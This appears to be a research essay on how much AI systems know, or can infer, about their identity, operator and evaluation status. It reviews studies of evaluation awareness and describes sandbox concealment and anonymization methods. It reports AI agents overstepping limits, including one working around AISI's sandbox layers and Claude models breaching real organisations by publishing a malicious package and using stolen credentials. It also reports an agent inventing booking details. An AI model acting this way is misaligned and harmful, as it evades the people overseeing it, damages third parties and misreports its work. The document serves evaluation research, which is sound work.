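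Compared with members of the public, famous AI figures lowered Claude's confidence in its choices by 1.4 percentage points and its estimate of its chance of solving a problem by 1.5 points. Grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. Claude also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. The invented colleagues had similar but weaker effects.

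The effect varied widely between people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, stated confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for the public. Claude was 7.3 points less likely than average to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Outright refusals hardly changed on average. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

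The researchers then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered stated confidence in 22 of the 24, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. No model's confidence rose significantly. But when they ran all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, Askell came 45th and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect. "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came second. Because the name is invented, either the employer mattered or part of the ranking is noise.

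The newest models rarely mention the user's identity in their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of cases, but the latest Claude and GPT models in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The changes in behaviour remain, however. Even with reasoning turned off, Claude's confidence fell by about 5 points for Askell.

The study probably overstates how widespread such effects are, because the researchers expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. The tasks they dropped tended to have more clear-cut answers. They also mostly measured short replies, including what Claude said it would do, so the results may not predict what an agent does over a long task.

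A model might adjust to the person it is addressing in the same way regardless of who runs it. The closest evidence about operators comes from the invented colleagues with work addresses, but their employers were AI laboratories, safety organisations and universities, so a hospital's name might have no effect.

### The model's own name and developer

Lehr and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o readily accepted one-line false identities, provide more direct evidence. They also asked models to match company names with words such as "love" and "hate". GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its pairings when the prompt called it by its true name, but in 10% when the prompt called it Gemini. When the prompt gave no name, GPT-4o showed no significant preference between GPT and its competitors.

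These preferences also affected advice. Posing as hospital staff, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale:

| Identity in the prompt | Rating of a GPT-powered chatbot | Rating of a Gemini-powered chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

In 20 of 24 such comparisons, involving job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option linked to their assigned identity. The differences were often under a quarter of a point, but telling the models to be neutral did little to reduce them.

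Newer models can favour their developer without being given a false identity. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, after the user had mentioned possibly investing in one AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

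In another test, a user with an interesting job asked for research to help them decide whether to take a better-paid but duller one. Claude Fable 5 often cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful, which here is a reason to accept the offer. It cited the paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

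These tests changed the company in the question but not what the model knew about itself. Claude might favour Anthropic because of what it learned about the company in training, whether or not it identifies itself as Anthropic's product. In the investment test, Claude often said it had a conflict of interest because it worked for Anthropic, which suggests that its identity played some part. Repeating the test with a prompt that called Claude by a competitor's name would be a better check.

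Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, examined identity in a game between models. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. If a player contributes C points and the pool receives T in total, that player earns

(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

Each point in the pool returns 0.8 points to each player, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But if both players contribute everything, they earn 16 points each, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

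The prompt called the opponent either "another AI agent" or the model's own name. In the first experiment, this wording changed average contributions by up to about four points. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed less to a supposed copy of themselves when both were told to put the group first, and about three points more when both were told to be selfish.

Most of this difference disappeared in a second experiment, when the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasons. The three-point increase between selfish players shrank to about half a point or less. In a third experiment, four copies of Sonnet 4 actually played each other. When told to put the group first, they now contributed up to 2.5 points more if the prompt named their opponents. The effect therefore depends heavily on the set-up.

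The game also varied only the opponent's name, so its design depended on each model knowing its own name. GPT-4o can easily mistake itself for Claude when no prompt identifies it, and may have taken "GPT-4o" for another player. Sonnet 4 once reasoned that an opponent called Claude Sonnet 4 must be "another AI", which suggests that it did not recognise the name as its own.

### Believing that it is being tested

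There is more evidence on tests, and it is more contradictory. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models, most of them fairly small, with and without an added statement about the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%.

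A statement that the situation was a test lowered compliance, but a statement that it was real lowered compliance even further, to 12.2%. The models may have been more careful because both statements implied that the answer mattered, rather than to look good to an examiner. The researchers tried four statements on each model, and only 21 of the 140 resulting changes were statistically significant.

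Larger models may react more strongly. According to *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an informal study, a prompt saying that safety researchers would review the response made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same prompt made a large Qwen model 22 points more likely to refuse. Claude may have taken the review as a sign that the request was legitimate research. An earlier experiment, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), changed models' test awareness by altering their internal activations, and the effects on safety behaviour also differed between models.

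*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted text about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This barely changed the models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom, by contrast, found that expressing the belief that it was being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety test. Differences between the models and tests may explain the disagreement.

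A model can also behave differently without mentioning a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When researchers asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Studies that look only at models' written reasoning could therefore miss much of the effect.

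The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that a model can behave better when it recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. These features also respond to things other than tests, so the model's belief about whether it was being tested may not explain the whole change.

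Awareness of a test can also hide a bias. Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. Most models shifted their estimates in favour of the good cause. A note saying that the prompt was an evaluation reduced this bias on average, so a tester who included one would underestimate the bias.

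### Which facts have researchers varied?

| Identity fact | What researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That the system is an AI | Nothing in these experiments | Unknown |
| Which model it is | The model's name in the prompt (Lehr and colleagues) | Preferences usually followed the assigned name |
| Which model it is | The opponent's name (Long and Teplica) | Contributions rose or fell, depending on the set-up |
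| Who developed it | The developer implied by the assigned name (Lehr and colleagues) | Preferences between companies shifted with it |
| Who developed it | The company in the question (Betley and colleagues) | Claude favoured Anthropic; GPT showed no bias in advice to users |
| Who operates it | Only the user's identity and employer (Zhong and colleagues) | Small average shifts, larger for a few people |
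| Whether it is being tested | Statements about grading or review (Nayan and colleagues and others) | From almost nothing to large changes in either direction |

The evidence that this knowledge matters is strongest for the model's name and developer, but mainly on questions about AI companies and their products. A chemistry assistant planning a synthesis, for example, has little opportunity to favour its developer. None of these experiments varied whether a model knew it was an AI, so they do not test Byrnes's argument that a system needs a self-model to plan for its own survival.

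### Reasons to tell a system what it is

People ask assistants whether they are human, which model they are using and who receives their data. A system that does not know can say so, but it may give a competitor's name instead. A system trained on human writing and given no information about AI might claim to be a person.

Claude needs to know what it is to follow some of the rules in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. An operator may give Claude another name and personality, and may ask it not to reveal which model a product uses. But Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and should not directly deny being Claude. To follow these rules while playing a persona, it has to know which parts of its prompt are fiction.

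In the constitution, Anthropic also commits to telling Claude what it needs to know about its situation, but acknowledges that it must balance honesty towards Claude against testing it in artificial scenarios. Anthropic also says that Claude should give the company's interests no special weight in its advice, except for harm that Claude's own conduct could cause the company. Claude's answers about investments and job offers suggest that it does not yet fully meet this standard. A model has to know that it has a conflict of interest before it can deliberately correct for it.

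OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions above the user's. Text from tools has no authority by default. Users can waive the rule that the model must be honest with them, but operators can't waive it for them. To apply these rules, a model needs to know whether each instruction came from OpenAI, the operator, the user or a tool, but it doesn't need to know the operator's name.

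Some rules do depend on the name. An agent that negotiates a contract, for instance, has to know which side it represents.

A known identity may also make a model harder to manipulate. Lehr and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that assigning a model a persona sometimes gets it to break its rules because the persona replaces the model's identity. In the giraffe task, Betley and colleagues found that Anthropic's chat prompt often greatly reduced Claude's bias. That prompt identifies Claude and Anthropic but also contains many other instructions, so the identification may not have caused the reduction.

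### Does the law require the system to know?

Disclosure laws generally require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but usually not which model it is.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and reach them by the first interaction. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date this duty starts to apply.

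American disclosure rules vary by state. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about whether it is artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, California has also required operators of companion chatbots to display a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to say so when a customer clearly asks.

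A company can meet most of these duties without telling the system anything. It can put a permanent notice above a chat window, play a recording before a voice agent speaks, or have the harness add a line to every e-mail. Utah's rule is harder to meet this way because the question comes up during the conversation, but a separate filter could detect the question and give a fixed answer.

None of this would stop a system that doesn't know it is an AI from claiming to be human a few messages later. The company would then struggle to argue that its disclosure had been clear. It could check every reply for such claims, but telling the system that it is an AI would be simpler and probably more reliable.

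### Which systems could do without the knowledge?

Withholding information about identity makes the most sense for systems that judge other AI systems. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents four answers to each question and asked them to choose the best. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models. On mathematical proofs, where a fair grader would choose each label 25% of the time, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%.

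Instructing Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to load only the questions and answers made both unbiased on a set of everyday questions. The agents could still know what they were, but they no longer saw whose work they were judging. An operator can remove labels showing who produced the work much more easily than a model's knowledge of itself.

The operator cannot always remove the labels, because an investor who wants to compare AI companies needs their names in the report. The operator might try to hide the system's own identity instead. GPT-4o lost its preference when its prompt did not name it, but a model that learned its name in training might keep the preference. Giving the model a competitor's name would only shift the bias toward that competitor.

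A fictional name might work better. When Lehr and colleagues told models they were "Kingo", from a fictitious company called Ramp AI, the models preferred Kingo and Ramp AI. Nobody can invest in Ramp AI, so this preference might be harmless. The researchers did not test whether a model called Kingo would compare real companies fairly.

A safety test should hide from the system only the fact that it is being tested, and a developer can do this while still telling the model what it is. If the finished product's prompt will name the model and its developer, the test should use the same prompt, because removing the names could change the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

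A general chat assistant should know that it is an AI and which company is responsible for it, since its users will ask. This knowledge matters less for a tool that takes a molecule and returns a way to make it, because the tool has no conversations and makes no decisions about whom to trust. Its operator can show the model's name on the screen where the chemist reads the result.

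## What happened when people tried to hide the operator from an agent?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, repeatedly failed to hide its own name from an agent. AISI describes the attempt in an April 2026 blog post, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments*.

### An agent in a government sandbox

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that keeps notes about itself and its user in files such as `SOUL.md` and `USER.md`. AISI ran it in a sandbox on its research platform. At first the sandbox could not reach outside networks, only internal proxies, programs that pass an agent's requests to language models. AISI then told OpenClaw to explore its surroundings and learn as much as it could about how and why it was there.

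| What OpenClaw worked out | Where it found the evidence |
|---|---|
| The name of the organisation | Domain names in the network configuration and in certificates |
| The full name of an AISI employee | A user name in the container's DNS settings |
| The cloud provider and the specific hardware | Hardware identifiers and system version strings |
| How AISI routes and authenticates requests to models | OpenClaw's own configuration files |
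| A history of AISI's research themes | A list of over a thousand fine-tuned models |

Most of these artifacts served a practical purpose. A server presents a certificate to prove that it owns its domain name, so the certificate has to contain the name. DNS settings tell a computer how to look up network addresses, and a shared platform may well use people's user names to keep their containers apart. OpenClaw needed its configuration files to reach a model.

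The list of models, returned by a single API request, is the least obvious source. Researchers often name a fine-tuned model after the experiment they made it for. Although a single name reveals little, OpenClaw used a thousand of them to reconstruct a chronology that AISI called accurate. Somebody who searched the sandbox only for the institute's name could easily have missed the list.

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round of prompting, but OpenClaw repeatedly recovered the same information by more inventive means. At one point AISI added a layer to conceal its internal addresses and gave the agent dummy keys. The agent got around the layer by connecting to outside services, and again found AISI's domain name in certificates. By then, AISI had therefore either relaxed its block on outside networks or left a gap in it. A completely closed sandbox would have stopped this route, but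 the user name and the list of models were inside the sandbox's own network.

OpenClaw also worked out that it was in a test. According to AISI, it inferred this from the nature of its deployment and from what it already knew about AISI's work. A model that had never read about AISI could have found the name without drawing this conclusion. The name of a different kind of operator, such as a hospital, would not have suggested a test.

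AISI was worried about security as well as the validity of its tests. Many of the tests require an agent to use websites, code repositories and other services that AISI does not control. An agent that has learned its operator's name or the layout of the internal network could include it in a request to one of these services, either through its own reasoning or by following instructions on a malicious web page. It could also use what it knows about the network to look for a way out.

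### How far the result carries

The experiment is good evidence that a capable agent could find the information. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents find such information while doing other work, because AISI had told this agent to look for it.

OpenClaw also had a general-purpose shell, so it could run almost any command and read almost any file its account could open. The chemistry assistant had only two tools, one for reactions and one for stock, so it could not have read the DNS settings. If the task allows it, an operator who wants to hide something may do better to remove the shell than to clean up what the shell can reach.

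The experiment involved one agent on one platform, and AISI did not name the language model behind OpenClaw or give the number of rounds in its post. The platform was probably hard to clean. Researchers have trained over a thousand models on this shared system, so it has accumulated far more traces than a new container built for a single job.

The repeated failures are more likely to generalise than the individual findings. Organisations copy their names into many settings, and engineers rarely record where. An agent can identify the operator from a single copy, so the operator has to find and remove every one to stay hidden.

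### What agents notice when nobody asks

An agent processing a refund has no reason to inspect certificates, and researchers have not measured how often such an agent works out who runs it. The closest evidence available is counts of how often agents remark, unprompted, that their surroundings look simulated, though that concerns a different fact about identity.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers from eight countries and the European Commission studied fraud and leaks of sensitive information by giving two models the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. All of the tools were simulated and returned invented results. In English, the larger model made remarks that suggested it was aware of the simulation in at least two runs, and the smaller one did so in at least five. Together, these were at least 7 of the 312 English runs, or about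 2%. The testers ran each task only once per model and language, and did not count such remarks in the other eight languages.

Seah and colleagues attribute much of this to the tools. For instance, their imitation of GitHub's search did not support a common way to search by user, and agents kept trying it because it works on the real site. The researchers recommend copying the formats of popular services closely, partly to make a simulation harder to recognise.

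The tools do not explain every case. One task was to invent a person and apply for an American social security number in that person's name. A model complied, called the task an "exercise", and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. The text alone does not show whether the model took such a blatant request for a test or called the fraud a simulation as an excuse to go ahead.

Many of those tasks were crimes or contained hidden attacks, which ordinary users seldom supply. A later study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), used ordinary office work. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three models on twelve tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, handling a refund and booking a flight. Each institute built its own environment and ran every task ten times per model, for a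 total of 720 runs.

The institutes worked hard to make the setup realistic because agents in earlier exercises had reacted to obviously simulated tools. They used tool servers that companies use, or close copies of them. Their code repository included files and history unrelated to the task. They adjusted timestamps to fit the story, masked local domains and file paths, and connected the agents to a real Slack workspace.

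Explicit awareness of a simulation was rare, and Baek and colleagues found it only in the flight-booking task. They didn't report how many runs showed it, but that task made up 60 of the 720 runs, so the share was at most about 8% if they found every case. They may have missed some, because people reviewed a 10% sample of the runs and then searched other runs for the unusual behaviour they had seen in the sample.

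Both reported cases began when something failed. In one, the site rejected a card number, so the agent decided it was on a test or demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. In the other, the booking site would not open. The agent declared that this was a "demo/test environment", made up the reservation details and began adding the flights to the user's calendar. That would have been a serious error if the site had merely been down.

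An agent that believes a website is a demonstration does not quite hold a belief about itself, either. A human assistant might think a booking site was a demonstration if it rejected a valid card, but would not conclude that anyone was examining assistants.

### When the setting itself looks like a test

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study AISI researchers designed to find out why models misbehave, reported much higher counts. The researchers put 23 models in eleven fictional workplaces, each with an opportunity to do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the AI down. GPT-5 then read 54,398 transcripts from models whose reasoning was visible to the researchers, looking for signs that the model suspected a test or an artificial scenario.

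GPT-5 judged the agent convinced in 10,470 transcripts and unsure in 8,460, about 35% in total. The researchers scanned thousands of transcripts from some models and only 110 from others, including GPT-4o, so this figure is not an average across models. When they checked the positive results by hand, those from models other than Claude were false or ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced a suspicion in 30% of 6,794 transcripts and was unsure in most of those.

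Opus 4.5's rate also varied between workplaces: it was about 2% where the model sorted messages for a chief executive and 69% in a scenario adapted from a published study of misbehaving agents. The model might have recognised the published scenario from its training data, which might explain some of the high rate but cannot explain all of it, because two other scenarios adapted from the same study produced rates of only 14% and 16%.

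Järviniemi and colleagues varied twelve features of these workplaces independently, which allowed them to estimate how much each one contributed. They did this for the three Claude 4.5 models:

- A conflict between the model's goals and those of the people around it at most doubled the odds that the model would voice a suspicion, and so did a threat to replace or restrict the model. Doubling the odds would raise a rate of 30% to about 46%.
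- Two subtler features had effects of similar size: whether anyone would review the model's actions, and whether misbehaviour would achieve anything.
- The amount of irrelevant material, such as extra e-mails to sort, had a modest effect on two of the three models.
- The label under which the model wrote its reasoning sometimes had an effect, but in no clear pattern.

The researchers had expected conflicts and threats to matter more, since the scenarios often discussed them at length. No single feature seems to reveal a test, and removing the most dramatic one would still leave much of the suspicion. The researchers had also adjusted all eleven workplaces until models misbehaved in them, so the 35% is weak evidence about agents doing routine work such as filing expenses. None of the twelve features was a trace of a real operator, such as a certificate or a user name.

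On the routine tasks, agents seldom said that anything was wrong. This is only partly reassuring, because all of these counts depend on what models write down, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. An agent may also notice the operator's name but not mention it because it is irrelevant to the task.

### An empty room

AISI doubts that stripping the sandbox of everything the task does not need would solve the problem raised by OpenClaw's findings, since an agent can infer from an empty environment that it is in a test. A computer that people work on fills up with old downloads, abandoned projects and other people's files, so a sandbox with one user, no history and no network looks as if somebody prepared it.

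How much a bare environment reveals depends on how common such environments are in ordinary use. Suppose that 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary jobs run in one. A bare environment then multiplies the odds that the agent is in a test by four. If one run in twenty is a test, the probability rises from 5% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, and the real multiplier may be lower for coding agents, because many companies now give them a fresh container for each job.

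The study of fictional workplaces is only a rough check on this idea. Even its sparser versions had several e-mails or security alerts to deal with, so the modest effect of adding more does not rule out a larger effect from having nothing at all.

Stripping an environment also makes more things fail. In the flight-booking task, agents started talking about a demonstration when a card or website did not work. An agent without network access will run into many such failures. A tool stripped of some functions may behave like the imitation GitHub search, which rejected requests that the real one accepts.

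Removing identifying details from a sandbox can therefore hide who runs a test while giving the agent more reason to think it is being tested. It can also cause problems when there is no test. If the chemistry assistant works in an environment with no names, history or other users, it might wrongly conclude that its real work is a test, and that belief can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

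Filling the environment with realistic clutter would help, as the Singaporean and Korean institutes found when they built their own environments. But people have to write the clutter and make it consistent, because a repository whose entire history dates from the same afternoon is more suspicious than one with no history.

### Safe names that look false

An operator who removes the real names from an environment has to replace them, because servers still need addresses, companies need websites, and employees need e-mail accounts.

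The internet's technical standards reserve several names for this purpose, including `example.com` and any name ending in `.test`, `.example` or `.invalid`. They also reserve some blocks of numerical addresses. Nobody can register these names, so an agent that sends a password or an attack to a server at `valdor.invalid` cannot reach a stranger's computer by mistake.

These reserved domain names are also easy to recognise. The standards that reserve them are public, programmers use them constantly in documentation, and no real company has a website that ends in `.invalid`. The chemistry assistant's prompt shown earlier contained the address `j.meier@valdor.example`. A capable model that noticed the ending would know the address was made up, and might reasonably suspect that the rest of the prompt was too.

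An invented name that looks ordinary avoids this, but it may belong to somebody. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during security tests. Irregular, the company whose environment the tests used, said it normally checks its fictional names against real ones. In one case the check had missed a real but little-known domain. Irregular responded by repeating the check before every run, because people constantly register new domains.

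Repeating the check would not have prevented another of the three breaches. In that test, Claude found a fictional company's instructions telling new programmers to install a package from PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package did not exist, so Claude was able to write a malicious one and publish it under that name. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real machines installed it. One belonged to a security firm, and Claude used credentials it obtained there to go further into the firm's systems. A check for existing packages would have found no overlap because nobody had taken the name.

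One proposal is for testers to register ordinary-looking names in advance, buying a plausible domain for each fictional company and publishing a harmless placeholder for each fictional package. The names then look like any others, and neither a stranger nor the agent can claim them. A tester who owns a domain can also get an ordinary certificate for it, which is harder for a name that exists only inside the sandbox.

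Registering real domains costs more than using a reserved name. The tester has to pay for each domain and keep renewing it, since a stranger could take over one that lapses. Every public library of software needs its own placeholder. An agent with internet access could look up when a domain was registered, and doubt a company that claims to be twenty years old but has had its address for three weeks. Registering a domain under the tester's own name would show the agent who runs the test. Once a test becomes well known, its domain names become recognisable, so the tester has to buy new ones.

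Registration also covers only the names the tester thought of. An agent can publish a package under a name it invents, or attack a real company unrelated to the story. AISI's own tests in July 2026 deliberately allowed internet access, and AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, in a report that Willison quotes. Closing the network would prevent far more harm than choosing better names, but that isn't possible for tests that need the live web.

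An operator that rewrites tool outputs to hide its name faces the same choice. If the chemistry assistant's harness replaces the company's domain with one ending in `.invalid`, the assistant can tell that somebody has edited the text. If the harness substitutes an ordinary-looking domain that the operator doesn't own, the assistant may e-mail an unpublished synthesis to the domain's real owner.

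## What would it take to remove every clue?

A system could learn nothing about its identity from its surroundings if everything it observed would look the same whoever had built it or was running it. This standard is much stricter than removing names, and it has an exact form. Let Y be the fact to hide, such as which company operates the system, and let Z be everything the system observes, from the first line of its prompt to the last tool output. The standard requires

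P(Z = z | Y = a) = P(Z = z | Y = b)

for every possible observation z and every pair of companies a and b. The chemistry assistant would then be exactly as likely to read any given text at one company as at another.

Mutual information measures how far a real system falls short of this. It is the average number of bits by which the observations reduce uncertainty about the hidden fact:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) × log₂ [P(z, y) / (P(z) × P(y))]

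The sum runs over every combination of observation and company. It is zero if the standard holds and positive otherwise. The folder name from the earlier example appears in 90% of the systems a company runs and in 30% of other systems. If the odds start even, finding the folder raises the probability that the company runs the system to 75%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 12.5%. On average, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.70, so the mutual information is about 0.30 bits.

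An operator cannot confirm that every clue is gone by checking them one at a time. Suppose two companies each write half their logs in German and half in English, and each uses local time in half its logs and universal time in the rest. One company always uses local time in its German logs, while the other always uses it in its English logs. Neither the language nor the time format identifies the company by itself, but the two together do.

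The formula also covers only what the system observes. A model that learned its own name in training would still know it.

### Confinement and noninterference

Computer scientists have worked on requirements like this since the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to a program somebody else wrote and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking its messages and files is not enough, because the program could vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called such routes covert channels, since nobody intended them to carry information.

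Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer stated the requirement mathematically in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Here, the operator's identity takes the place of the first group, and the model that of the second. If another company ran the chemistry assistant and the assistant made the same requests, every tool output would have to stay the same. Where software behaves randomly, the probabilities of the outputs would have to stay the same, which is the zero-information standard again.

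A proof of noninterference covers only the channels that its author has listed. For the chemistry assistant, the list would include at least these:

- the system prompt, tool descriptions and memory files;
- the wording, order and length of each tool output;
- which requests fail, and with what error;
- how long each request takes;
- anything the assistant can change and later read back, such as a file.

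Timing is also a clue, and it is easy to overlook because a language model has no clock of its own. An agent with a command line can check the time before and after a request, and one without can often compare timestamps in its tool outputs. If a stock lookup takes 20 milliseconds at one company and 400 at another, the delay is a clue even when the text is identical. The harness could make every reply take equally long, but then every tool would be as slow as the slowest.

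Some channels have to carry information about the operator. The tool `check_stock` reports which chemicals this particular company has, so its output would be useless if it were the same everywhere. The operator can only decide what to let through and then try to prove that nothing else gets through. For example, the tool could report whether a chemical is available but not its supplier or building. Security researchers call this kind of deliberate exception declassification.

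Which model the system is cannot meet the standard either, as long as the harness returns the model's own distinctive replies to its context.

### Why deleting names falls short

Records can contain enough information to identify people even after their names are removed. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) described how to match medical records without names to voter lists, using the ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex given in both. One list had 54,805 voters, but its five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates allowed 365,000 combinations, so most combinations could belong to at most one voter.

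Sweeney found that these three facts probably made 87% of people in the United States unique, or 216 million out of 248 million, as quoted by InterPARES Trust. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census instead of the 1990 one and got 63%. Even the lower figure is high for three facts that few people would consider identifying.

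Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, analysed a standard for releasing such data more safely. A release is k-anonymous if nobody can distinguish any person's record from those of at least k − 1 other people in it. The usual way to achieve this is to make the details coarser. The same method works for operators, as in this invented example with six of them:

| Operator | Details in the original log | Details after coarsening |
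|---|---|---|
| Chemical company | Basel, database 4.2.1 | Europe, database 4 |
| University | Vienna, database 4.2.3 | Europe, database 4 |
| Hospital | Leeds, database 4.1.0 | Europe, database 4 |
| Paint maker | Osaka, database 5.0.1 | Asia, database 5 |
| Battery maker | Seoul, database 5.0.2 | Asia, database 5 |
| Food laboratory | Pune, database 5.1.0 | Asia, database 5 |

The original details identify every operator. After coarsening, each operator shares its details with two others, so the log is 3-anonymous. It still doesn't meet the zero-information standard, because if all six operators are equally likely, the log narrows the candidates from six to three, which leaks one bit.

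The guarantee also depends on knowing which details an observer could use. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that the first step is to list the quasi-identifiers, which are the fields an attacker is likely to know already. For an agent with web search, that list has no obvious limit. If a log line also mentions a fungicide trial, the agent can probably rule out the university and the hospital, leaving only one of the three candidates.

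The commenter on Byrnes's 2019 post who doubted that anyone could clean an oracle's data well had worked for a company that collected personal information to sell insights about advertising. The company scrubbed the data to the legal standard before exporting it from or to Europe. It later found that it could still use the scrubbed data to narrow any customer down to about three people on average. If the data covered a million people (an invented figure), identifying one of them would take about 20 bits, and the scrubbed records would still have contained about 18.

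Matching records used to take structured data or a patient investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed that language models can now do it from ordinary text. They collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, summarised what each had written there, and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues note that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find than people trying to hide.

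An agent trying to identify its operator would have some advantages over these investigators. It may have only a few thousand plausible candidates to consider, and it can keep reading tool outputs for as long as it works. But a small company may have left far less information about itself on the web than a talkative forum user has.

### Four ways to treat one log line

Suppose the chemistry assistant's stock tool returns this invented line:

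`2026-09-14 08:12:07 +0200 valdor-bsl-07 jmeier check_stock found 3 of 4, retry 1`

It contains the company, the city, a server number, an employee and a time zone. The assistant needs to know only that one of four chemicals is missing. The operator could treat the line in four ways:

| Treatment | What the assistant reads | What still leaks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the names | `2026-09-14 08:12:07 +0200 check_stock found 3 of 4, retry 1` | Time zone, working hours, log format | The assistant cannot tell which server needed a retry |
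| Use a constant placeholder | `2026-09-14 08:12:07 +0200 [HOST] [USER] check_stock found 3 of 4, retry 1` | The same details, and the fact that somebody edits the logs | All servers look alike, so a faulty one is hard to spot |
| Use a consistent false identity | `2026-09-14 08:12:07 +0200 tarnel-vie-03 akoch check_stock found 3 of 4, retry 1` | The same details, the number of servers and users, and any real name the harness misses | The harness has to translate names in both directions; the assistant believes something false |
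| Rebuild the line from allowed fields | `check_stock: requested 4, found 3` | The stock result | Somebody has to write a template for every tool; the retry disappears |

A false identity preserves the most useful structure. If `tarnel-vie-03` appears in every failed request, the assistant can still work out that one server is faulty. But every tool has to use the same false names, and those names have to fit the details left unchanged. If even one error message contained the real company's name, the assistant would see two companies, and a web search would show which one was real.

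Rebuilding the line is the only one of these treatments that an engineer can verify without thinking of every clue in advance. The rebuilt line depends only on two numbers, so if those numbers do not depend on who runs the system, the line does not either, whatever the original contained. If the template cannot read the original, it has to return a fixed error, because passing the original through would undo the protection. AppSci-Bench's approved fields follow the same principle. Rebuilding does not work for a web page or a chemist's notes, which have no fields to choose from. A rebuilt log may also look suspiciously bare to an agent that expects ordinary clutter.

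Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, compared similar treatments of free text. They generated 822 interviews about work, based on public facts about real people, and removed all personal names. Models then had to work out whom each interview described. To compare treatments, Wen and Li used 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and ran twelve combinations of model and settings on each version:

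| Treatment of the interview | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the first removal of names | 75.1% |
| Masking all named entities, such as places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

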